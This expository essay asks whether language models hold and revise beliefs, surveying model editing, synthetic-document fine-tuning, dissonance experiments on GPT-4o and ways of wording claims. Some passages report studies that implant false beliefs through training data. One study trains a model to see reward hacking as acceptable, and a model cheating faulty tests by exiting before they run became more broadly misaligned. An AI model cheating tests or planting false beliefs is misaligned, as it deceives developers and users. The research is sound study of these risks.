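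It is also unclear whether the believer is the same before and after the change. If the believer is the network with its particular weights, new weights make a new believer, and the developer can keep the old weights and run both versions side by side. The change counts as a revision only if a model can stay the same model when its weights change, much as people stay the same when their brains change. Companies already talk this way when they announce an "update".

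### Three ways to change a fact

The most common method is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples. Software calculates which way to shift each weight to make the desired text more probable, shifts the weights slightly and repeats. Many experiments use a version called LoRA that needs less computing power. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them.

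*Targeted editing* tries to change a single fact directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, AlphaEdit. In one example, they tried to make a model believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a lookup table, in which the activity representing "the optimal temperature for cake baking" retrieves "350°F". It alters the weights so that the same activity retrieves "450°F".

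*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on generated text in which the new claim is true. Researchers first describe a world where, for example, cakes bake at 450°F, and include supporting details. A language model then plans and writes textbook pages, news articles and academic papers set in that world. Slocum and colleagues typically mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained the target model to predict all this text, just as it had been trained on its original data.

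If any of these methods changes a belief, the effects should reach beyond one sentence. Someone who believed 450°F was the right baking temperature would program a smart oven to that temperature. They would also expect commercial bakeries to have safety rules for hotter ovens, and might budget more for maintenance because the ovens would wear out sooner.

### Early experiments

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested whether corrections spread in this way. Suppose a model wrongly denies that a viper is a vertebrate. Once corrected, it should also accept the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the consequence that a viper has a brain. But it should not change its answers about whether a viper is venomous or whether Chile is a country, because the correction doesn't settle either question.

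The models had only about 100 million parameters, and their consistency across paraphrases was below 70%. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Correcting several beliefs in a row was also much harder than correcting one. When the researchers changed beliefs one at a time and recorded which others changed as a result, they found many nonsensical connections. These results are weak evidence about current models, but later researchers continued to test what follows from an edit as well as the edit itself.

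In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson studied training in which the model's own views play a larger part. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that could only describe the order of 200 objects. If one object comes before a second, and the second before a third, the first must come before the third, so they could check the models' degrees of belief against logic.

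After the initial training, those degrees of belief were incoherent. The models then wrote texts expressing their provisional beliefs and trained on those texts, which gradually made the beliefs more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, further self-training also adjusted the models' degrees of belief in related sentences, roughly as Bayes's rule requires. Without self-training, the models did not keep their beliefs coherent as they learned.

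Updating a model's weights based on what it writes is closer to revision than an ordinary edit is, because the model's existing beliefs help determine what it writes. But a language that describes only order cannot express where evidence came from or whether to trust it.

### What else should change?

Testing an edit's consequences requires knowing what they should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers often don't know. Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The two could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. If the developer makes the model believe that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can list everything that would have to change.

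Even the viper example is difficult. The 2021 test counted venom as neutral because a vertebrate may or may not be venomous. The 2024 paper points out that learning that an animal is a vertebrate should still change one's credence that it is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much. The right change also depends on the model's background beliefs, which researchers rarely check before an edit.

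Edits also usually come without a source. A developer who trains a model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" gives it no reason to believe the claim. If a user made the same claim in conversation, we would probably want the model to doubt it. Researchers who test editing methods therefore have to decide whether a model should accept every edit or resist false ones.

Hase and colleagues also doubt that editing a model uses any ability it may have to revise beliefs. A few training steps can make "Cowboy Carter" a more probable completion of "Beyoncé's latest album is", but those steps only train the model further in next-token prediction. Its earlier training used fixed collections of text and fixed human ratings, and neither required it to take in new facts over time. Hase and colleagues mention one finding that points the other way: models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning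 from sources that have proved informative.

This argument applies more strongly to changes in the weights than to changes within a conversation. Training text is full of corrections, arguments and people changing their minds. A model that learns to predict such text may learn how evidence should affect what comes later in the same text, but it gets no comparable training in how its own weights should change.

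### Comparison with an ideal Bayesian

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built a simplified world from 100,000 facts based on Wikidata, a public database. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on sentences about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to serve as the ideal reasoner. Some facts made others likely. A person's place of education, for instance, affected the probability of each occupation:

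probability of an occupation = sum over schools of (probability of the occupation given the school × probability that the person went there)

Suppose that 70% of people who went to a certain architecture school are architects, compared with 5% of people who went to a certain law school. If Arthur Green has a 95% chance of having gone to the architecture school and a 5% chance of having gone to the law school, the probability that he is an architect is

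0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.67

An edit that swaps the two chances should lower this to

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08

The researchers edited the language model with a small LoRA update for each new fact. The table shows only edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as one about the person's occupation. The error is the average gap between the model's probability and the ideal one.

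| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits made the changes the developer asked for and didn't affect other subjects, but they almost never made the further changes that should have followed. The model also often failed to affirm that the edited sentence "is true", even when it gave the sentence itself a high probability.

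The 1% figure makes the failure on dependent facts look worse than it is. The ideal reasoner inferred occupations only from schools, whereas the language model was also trained on sentences stating each person's occupation. Someone who had read many times that Arthur Green is an architect might reasonably still believe it after learning that he went to law school. The model was also tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Still, the result shows that an edit can fully change the targeted fact and leave the model with an incoherent account of the person.

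### How deeply do models believe implanted facts?

Slocum and colleagues tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 false claims. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, so they didn't contradict anything it had learned. Others contradicted recent news (a false report about a golfer's career) or specialist knowledge (a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane). The most extreme claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

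The researchers compared targeted editing and synthetic documents with a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. In the first set of tests, they checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, as in the examples of the smart oven and the bakery's budget. In the second set, they challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

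The third set applied truth probes to the model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's account of the research, if a probe trained on ordinary facts classifies an implanted falsehood as true, that suggests the model genuinely believes it. In a stricter version, the researchers added other implanted facts to the probe's training data and looked for any signal that distinguished the false ones from the true ones.

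| Method | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Resembled true statements internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing prompt | Mostly | Often abandoned | On the ordinary probe, but not the stricter one |
| Targeted editing | Rarely | Poorly | Poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly, except some extreme claims | Mostly on the ordinary probe; only the most plausible claims on the stricter one |

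Longer reasoning made little difference to claims implanted with documents. In a test, another model, Qwen3-32B, switched sides in at most about 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

These results are good evidence that training on documents does more than teach a model to repeat a sentence. But some of the implanted beliefs did not hold across contexts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

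The stricter probe is hard to interpret because it may detect something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that language.

Holding firm in a debate is also ambiguous evidence of belief, since on Helton's view a state that its holder cannot revise is not a belief. But a baker who had read thousands of books recommending 450°F would reasonably resist a few objections. A better test would compare how the model responds to strong and weak counter-evidence, and check whether it gives up implanted beliefs under the same conditions as ordinary ones.

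### Learning from documents marked as false

The tests so far concern what the model believes after training, not why it came to believe it. Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents' credibility. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

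The researchers then began every document with a warning that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. In another version, the warning identified which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the most extreme claims but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked the model whether these documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. The model could assess the evidence, but training either didn't use that ability or changed the weights regardless.

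Telling the model to pretend did make a difference. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt identified the claims as false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer expressed the beliefs. The same instruction was less effective when placed above ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

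The documents implanted a false claim more successfully when the original model assigned it a higher probability. This initial probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. A Bayesian would also need more evidence to accept an improbable claim. But training changes the weights according to how well the model predicts the text, and a model can predict a sentence without having any reason to think it true.

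### Beliefs that do not guide later learning

Beliefs also affect what people learn from later experience. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used this effect as a further test of belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning.

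Next, they trained it on programming problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, presumably because their original training links cheating with other bad behaviour. A model that really regarded this cheating as acceptable should have been less affected, but this one became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A prompt during training that called the cheating acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

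Documents could add a connection the model lacked. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. In AGM terms, the documents seem to have been better at expansion than at contraction, and revising a belief requires both. The study used only one base model and one set of programming problems, and whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values. But the study shows that a model can pass many tests of belief while an older association still shapes what it learns.

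### A prompt that works like training

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) blurs the distinction between weights and context. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a marked part of the prompt before the document. They then put a new false fact in the same place. The original model acted on such facts without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. After training on 100 facts, the figure was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%.

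The trained model sometimes invented supporting authorities and called the true account outdated. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also became much less prominent in its internal activity. But when a user pushed back, it gave up these facts more readily than models trained on documents about one fact did.

Here the weights give the model a lasting tendency to accept whatever appears in a certain place, but the particular belief lasts only as long as the prompt. A belief change within the context can therefore be just as unresponsive to reasons as one made by changing the weights.

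Sutradhar and Roger found that training models on one false fact made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and a made-up mineral. The prompt version largely avoided this side effect. Someone who learned a new temperature for baking cakes would not normally become less sure which places exist, so the side effect looks more like damage than a response to evidence.

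Putting evidence in the context doesn't guarantee a clean revision either. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) taught models a broad arithmetical rule and then an exception to it, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or examples in the prompt. With all three methods, models often extended the rule to new cases but applied the exception too widely, changing answers that should have stayed the same. A model with this weakness might learn that the museum opens on one holiday Monday and conclude that it opens on Mondays generally.

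### Learning, conditioning and brain surgery

A physical change to stored connections can still be a revision. When a visitor reads the closure notice and remembers it a month later, something in the visitor's brain has changed too. But the visitor could have noticed that the notice was a forgery, and would then have remembered a forgery instead of a closure. In the experiment with warnings, the model could recognise the false documents when asked, but for most claims its weights still changed in much the same way.

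People don't always learn as carefully as this visitor. Repetition makes a statement seem truer, and people often remember a claim after forgetting that its source was unreliable. Someone who comes to believe an advertising slogan this way has a new belief, but it would be misleading to say they revised their opinion in light of evidence. Training a model on documents marked as false resembles this kind of learning.

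Conditioning is further from revision. A person who eats oysters and then falls ill may be disgusted by oysters for years, even if they know the illness came from a virus they caught elsewhere. Their disgust conflicts with their own judgement of what happened. Training a model to produce a particular answer could have a similar effect if the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, roughly as happened with the dependent facts in the Bayesian comparison.

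Targeted editing is most like brain surgery. Suppose a surgeon reads the closure notice, considers it reliable and alters a patient's brain so that the patient wakes up convinced that the museum is closed on Mondays. The notice was good evidence and led to the change, but the surgeon, not the patient, weighed it. Likewise, when a developer checks a fact and then edits it into a model, the developer weighs the evidence.

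The patient may still have a real belief afterwards. They might plan around it, defend it and give it up on learning that the museum has changed its hours. A state can be a belief despite its strange origin, so the implanted-fact experiments can support the claim that models have beliefs even if implanting a fact is not belief revision.

In the museum conversation, by contrast, the model can respond to what the notice says and to signs that it is forged, but any change this produces normally ends with the chat. The patient with amnesia changed his mind even though he soon forgot the notice, so revision seems to depend more on responding to reasons than on the change lasting.

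### Systems that learn during use

A system that adjusts its weights while people use it might do both. The simplest design would train on every new message. The effects would last, but a forged notice might change the weights as much as a genuine one, for the same reason that warnings on synthetic documents mostly failed.

A better design would let the model first assess the notice in its context. If it found the notice credible, it would write out its conclusion and the consequences, and then be trained on that text. Betz and Richardson's models similarly trained on their own statements. The model's assessment would then help determine what it retained, as a person's assessment usually does when they read something and remember it. This would be closer to ordinary human revision than a conversation with fixed weights or an edit by a developer.

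It would also make the question of what holds the belief more pressing. If thousands of users shared the weights, one user's notice would change what the model told everyone else, including people whose conversations contained no evidence about the museum. If each user had a separate set of weights, the change would affect only the instances that served that user.

An experimenter could test such a system with two notices, one genuine and one that the model can recognise as a forgery when asked. After each notice, the system would update its weights, and the experimenter would ask in a new chat whether the museum is open on Mondays. If the model answered "closed" both times, the update would have absorbed the text regardless of the model's assessment. If it answered "closed" only after the genuine notice, its assessment would have controlled what it retained. The experimenter should then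 ask for a Monday itinerary, because the model might have retained the new opening hours and still recommend the museum's café.

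## Do human-like patterns of revision show human-like mental states?

If a system that learned from its conversations kept the news from a genuine notice and ignored a forgery, it would be doing what a careful person does. It is tempting to infer that it also thinks somewhat as a person does. Researchers make a similar inference when they give a language model a test that psychologists designed for people:

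1. When people show a certain pattern on the test, the pattern reveals a mental process.
2. A language model shows a similar pattern.
3. Therefore the model has a similar mental process.

The conclusion may be false even if both premises are true, because different processes can produce the same pattern. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, GPT-4o gave suspects higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, in a task modelled on an experiment with people. A juror might do the same after partly forgetting the earlier evidence, but a language model still has all of it in its input.

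### GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they do. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns how dangerous smoking is and, instead of quitting, might question the evidence or recall a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

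Psychologists often study dissonance by getting people to write an essay against their own view and then asking what they think. According to the classic theory, people move towards the essay's position if they believe they chose to write it. If someone ordered them to write it, they can blame the order and keep their view.

Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues (2025) gave this test to GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then said the next task was unrelated and told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It answered four questions on seven-point scales, including one about his overall leadership.

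In the first study, which used 150 conversations, the model rated Putin much higher after a favourable essay than after the control essay, and much lower after a hostile one. *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 2.16 for the favourable essays and 1.80 for the hostile ones. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The second study used 900 conversations and varied the model's apparent freedom. In half of them, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the rest, they said that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful, because they already had more of the other. They predicted that this would make no difference to a machine, but it did:

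| Essay | Shift from control, no choice | Shift from control, choice | Cohen's d, no choice | Cohen's d, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The shifts are measured in standard deviations of all the ratings in the study. Giving the model a choice made the shifts about a third larger in both directions. Lehr and colleagues checked whether this was because the model wrote better essays when it had a choice. They asked Claude 3.5 to rate the 600 essays about Putin, and controlling for quality and tone barely changed the result.

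The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood". They argue that if an agent's choice affects the result, there must be an agent, at least as a point of reference. They also write that the results do not show that GPT-4o is conscious or experiences dissonance as people do, and that the most likely explanation is "emergent mimicry" of human characteristics.

The data are not enough to show that the model has a self. To produce this result, a model only has to distinguish someone who volunteered from someone who obeyed an order. A novelist can make the same distinction when writing characters, without the characters needing selves.

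Lehr and colleagues also stress that these effects are far larger than those in people, but this doesn't show that the model's opinion moved further than a person's would. Cohen's d, the measure of effect size, is higher when ratings vary less. Ratings from runs of one model probably vary less than ratings from people with different politics, so the same movement on the scale would give the model a higher d.

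Even a real change of opinion would not be a rational revision, because writing the essay gave the model no new information about Putin. The researchers asked for ratings only after the essay, so they compared ratings from different conversations and did not track a change within any one conversation.

### Does the test work in people?

The first premise of the inference is less secure than textbooks suggest. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries and recruited 4,898 people. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some students that writing was voluntary and just told others to begin.

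The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions (d = −0.03). Students who argued for the policy did end up slightly more favourable to it than students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), whether or not they had a choice.

*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the same data according to how free each student reported feeling, and found that only those who felt free had moved towards the position they argued in their essay. This partly restores support for the classic theory. However, the students gave their opinions before reporting how free they had felt, so those who had come to like the policy may have remembered the task as more voluntary.

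GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice therefore resembles the textbook account of people more than it resembles how people behaved in the largest experiment. Language models also learn from textbooks. The instructions in the GPT-4o study were typical of dissonance research, so the model may have recognised the set-up and produced the result usually reported for it. Researchers could test this by training a model on text that excludes accounts of such experiments.

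*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also points out that a psychological test supports conclusions about a mental capacity only given plausible assumptions about what drives people's performance. Those assumptions may not hold for models. The essay test assumes that participants already had a view, regard the essay as their own act and then report what they think. Vaidis and colleagues could check some of this by asking many of the students for their opinions in an earlier session. A model asked for its true perceptions might instead keep answering as the essay's author.

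### The critics and the reply

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) repeated the first GPT-4o study in three versions. In each, either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The model's ratings shifted toward the essay's position whoever had written it. This is good evidence that dissonance isn't needed to explain the basic shift, since someone who only receives an essay has done nothing that conflicts with their own view.

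But this experiment did not vary choice, so it does not explain the more surprising result, which is that choice affected the ratings. Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that the essay's tone might carry over into the ratings, and they relied on the effect of choice to show that something else was happening too.

Cummins and colleagues reply more generally that any effect in a language model is a function of its context, and that trivial changes to a prompt can greatly alter the output. The first claim proves little, because everything a person says also depends on their brain and what they have heard, and psychologists still want to know how. The second claim is more useful because researchers can test it. They could offer the choice in many wordings and compare the effect with that of irrelevant changes to the same prompts.

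Gemma gave a visible earlier answer extra weight only when it took the answer to be its own, so the critics' further claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is too sweeping.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed mimicry, not sentience, and offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Part of the disagreement is about the term "cognitive dissonance", which Lehr and colleagues used in the published title in place of the preprint's "cognitive consistency". Psychologists define dissonance as an unpleasant state, and the study did not measure any such state.

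### What a model can learn from human text

Training on human writing could also explain almost any human-like result. In ordinary text, someone who volunteers to praise a leader probably likes that leader more than someone who praises him under orders. A model that has learned this regularity would rate Putin higher after "choosing" to praise him, even without discomfort or a drive to be consistent.

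Even under this explanation, the model may resemble people in one way. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as an onlooker would. If Bem is right, a person who thinks "I agreed to write this, so I must quite like him" is making a similar inference to the model's. Vaidis and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because students who argued for the unpopular policy also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted.

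### Simulating particular people

Other researchers compare models with people by asking a model to predict how someone's opinion will change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the UK. The participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then rated their agreement again. Six models then simulated each participant. Each model received the participant's initial ratings, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same comments.

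Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards agreement or disagreement, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual participants, the models' final ratings were wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. People kept their original opinion more often than the models did, but tended to move further when they changed it. The models made frequent small changes and mostly gave too many neutral answers.

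The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Their rankings barely correlated with the participants' rankings. A model tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was simulating, while people disagreed with one another. The wording of the statement also affected some models. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its simulated support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favoured one, but barely changed it when the statement opposed one. People's support fell by about 0.4 points with either wording.

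When the models also had to predict the initial opinions, all six produced final ratings that differed systematically from the participants'. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 12 open models and 341 participants from an earlier study. Each participant had rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to change their own. The models received only demographic and personality details, and their guesses about individuals' initial ratings correlated poorly with the actual ratings (at most 0.31).

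After seeing other people's ratings, the models generally changed their own more than the participants had. Proma and colleagues measured conformity by the correlation between how far someone started from the group's average and how far they moved towards it. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, but the difference was statistically significant for only eight.

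Both studies are good evidence against using models as substitutes for people in opinion research, but poor evidence about whether models have beliefs of their own. Someone who imitates their neighbour badly still has opinions, and those opinions may even be why the imitation is bad. Two thirds of the statements in Proma and colleagues' study were false, and the models that reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements more than people did. The researchers suggest that these models may have been better at spotting the false ones. If so, they simulated people poorly because they judged the statements more accurately than people did.

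Success would not have shown that a model had beliefs either. A polling company's formula may predict how voters will respond to a scandal without having an opinion about the scandal.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) examined how four models respond to challenges about 12 health claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. Clearly false claims hardly persuaded the models, but the models varied a lot in how easily other claims persuaded them. The study also measured internal signs of uncertainty in two open models and found that these signs were related to persuasion differently in each. Two models can therefore both be persuaded by a challenge even though their internal processes differ.

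### Shared function without a shared mechanism

The best reply in defence of similarity is that a model doesn't have to work like a brain to do what a brain does. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a model that learns a general method of addition different from the one people use. They argue that this model can really add, unlike one that has only memorised a huge table of sums, because its method works for new sums. They use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for dismissing an ability just because the underlying process isn't human.

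Representationalists and dispositionalists can both apply this reply to revision, because on their theories attention and cached vectors could in principle support a belief as well as neurons do. For both, revision depends on whether the model's response to evidence generalises.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against concluding from a failed test that a model lacks an ability. In one comparison, people seemed better than models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for the refusal to see human-like abilities in animals, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the related mistake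 of comparing models with an idealised human, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. The student who always shifts further after a free choice may be such an idealisation.

This defence still requires evidence that the function is the same. Researchers could test further predictions of dissonance theory. People can reduce dissonance by deciding that the issue is trivial or by denying responsibility for the essay, and earlier experiments found that they change their attitudes less after affirming something they value. If GPT-4o showed all these effects, its ratings would be much harder to explain as a carry-over of the essay's tone. If its ratings moved just as far after it had denied responsibility, the resemblance to dissonance would be superficial.

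### Four conclusions about similarity

The word "human-like" can refer to any of four conclusions, and each needs stronger evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Conclusion | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar output | The model's answers follow the same pattern as people's | The same test under comparable conditions, with varied wording |
| Similar function | Something in the model does the job that the mental state does in people | Success in new situations, sensible decisions, and the changes a theory predicts when conditions vary |
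| Similar mechanism | The model does that job through the same steps | Interventions on its internal activity, compared with evidence about people's brains and characteristic errors |
| Similar experience | Being in that state feels like something to the model, as it does to a person | A well-supported theory of consciousness that applies to machines, and evidence that the model meets its conditions |

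The GPT-4o study supports the claim that the model's output is similar to people's, though mainly to the pattern described in textbooks. It only weakly supports the claim of similar function, because it tested one topic and one way of responding to the conflict. A wider set of tests can reveal differences that are not visible in a single score. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* found that GPT models may be able to infer what other people think but, unlike people, don't do so spontaneously to resolve uncertainty.

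A claim that brains and language models use a similar mechanism has to specify the level of detail at which they are similar. It can't require the same wiring, since no two people have identical brains. If a brain and a model both kept a running estimate and adjusted it according to how reliable the new evidence was, they would share a mechanism in an important sense, even with completely different parts. Present evidence doesn't establish that they do, and the coin experiments suggest that some models instead make a new estimate from the original observations.

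Inferring similar experience from any of the other three conclusions requires a further theory. Dissonance is a useful test case because it is supposed to feel unpleasant. When Vaidis and colleagues asked students about this, those who had argued for the unpopular policy reported more discomfort. But the more uncomfortable students tended to be less favourable to the policy afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort had changed their minds. A shift in opinion is therefore unreliable evidence of discomfort even in people. Asking a model how it felt would help less than asking a student, because the model has learned from many human descriptions of feeling conflicted and could produce another without having the feeling.

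### Consciousness and moral status

Belief revision in general is even less closely tied to conscious experience than dissonance is. People often revise beliefs without noticing. After someone moves the kitchen clock, the rest of the household soon looks at the right wall, perhaps without anyone remembering a change of mind. If people can revise beliefs unconsciously, showing that a model revises beliefs would not show that it is conscious. Some philosophers would reply that only a conscious being can have beliefs. But they would need evidence that the model is conscious before they could agree that it had revised a belief, so they couldn't use the revision as that evidence.

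Moral status is a separate question. A being has it if its interests matter for its own sake. On one common view, they matter if the being can suffer or enjoy things. When a model corrects a mistake about a museum's opening hours, that is no evidence about whether it can. On another view, having goals of one's own and acting on them may be enough. Belief revision would then be relevant, because an agent that pursues goals has to learn when its plans won't work. But someone would still have to show that the goals are the model's own and not just the user's request restated.

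Failing to revise beliefs would not settle either question. A newborn can be in pain before it can revise beliefs, and a mind that existed for only one forward pass might feel something without lasting long enough to revise any.

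## How should researchers word their claims?

"The model revised its belief" is the shortest way to describe the result of the museum notice test, but readers will interpret it differently. An engineer may understand only that the output changed, a philosopher may ask which theory of belief the experimenter holds, and a journalist may write that the machine changed its mind. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several policies for avoiding this confusion. They disagree mainly about whether the word "belief" is useful enough to keep despite the confusion.

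### Avoiding mental terms or explaining them

People often say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, or that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Shanahan (2022) doesn't object to this in *Talking About Large Language Models*, because nobody takes it literally enough to try reasoning with the watch. But language models are so convincing that people may take such phrases literally. Shanahan adds that words such as "believes" and "thinks" obscure how the models work.

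He suggests that researchers could instead say a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and he praises a paper on model editing for calling what it edited "factual associations". Researchers should also make clear whether they mean the network alone or the whole system built around it.

Shanahan argues that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless its holder can update its beliefs using evidence from that world. When a user passes on the museum's closure notice, a chatbot that can open the museum's website can check it, but one that has only the user's message cannot.

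Shanahan explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he is concerned with how people use words and makes no claim about what models ultimately are. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He ranks systems from the bare network, through simple chatbots, to systems that process images, fetch web pages or control a robot, and "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. Many chatbots now search the web, so his policy lets researchers use the word more freely than it did in 2022, but that extra freedom doesn't apply to experiments with web access switched off.

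Avoiding mental terms makes sentences longer. A more serious objection is that it hides real regularities. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, warn against "underclaiming", or playing down what models do and learn. They argue that we attribute mental states to other people because this lets us predict their behaviour without knowing the complex processes behind it, and that the same could be true of models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) likewise say that part of the appeal of the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions is that, if it is true, we can explain models with the tools we already use for people and animals.

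If the notice leads a model to change its answer, move the visit, and cancel lunch, an author who avoids all mental terms can list the three changes but can't say what connects them.

The charge is fair against avoiding the word "belief" completely, but it applies much less to Shanahan's policy, which allows the word as shorthand as long as everyone understands it that way. A neutral technical term can also describe a regularity. For example, Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number from models' answers, and it would have predicted just as much if they had called it z.

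### Assumptions built into the method

Careful wording doesn't help much if researchers design their experiments on the assumption that a model works like a person. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that such assumptions affect research on language models from training to evaluation.

They began by measuring the language. They took 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model. They hid the word for the system and used a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

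score = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Among papers on large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The score doesn't distinguish careless metaphors from defined terms, so these figures measure how common such language is but not how often it misleads anyone.

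Ibrahim and Cheng think the assumptions behind these words matter more than the words themselves. One such assumption is that researchers should measure a model's abilities the way they would measure a person's. Tests designed for people can miss weaknesses peculiar to models, such as doing worse on tasks that are rare in the training data. Ibrahim and Cheng also point out that research on deception often presents what a model did in one context as a general trait.

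They recommend using both approaches rather than giving up human comparisons, which have inspired useful techniques and make complex systems easier to discuss. In research on belief revision, Belief-R adapts a psychology experiment, but researchers can also do things to a model that they could never do to a person, such as deleting its first answer or copying stored activity from one conversation into another. These interventions have revealed more about what models carry forward than the tests adapted from psychology have. They can't show whether models revise better or worse than people, but a researcher who only wants to know whether a model keeps an earlier belief doesn't need that comparison.

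### Quasi-belief and other substitutes

Researchers can leave the philosophical dispute open by using Chalmers's term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system really does. People who disagree about whether models have minds can still agree that the model first quasi-believed the museum was open and later quasi-believed it was closed.

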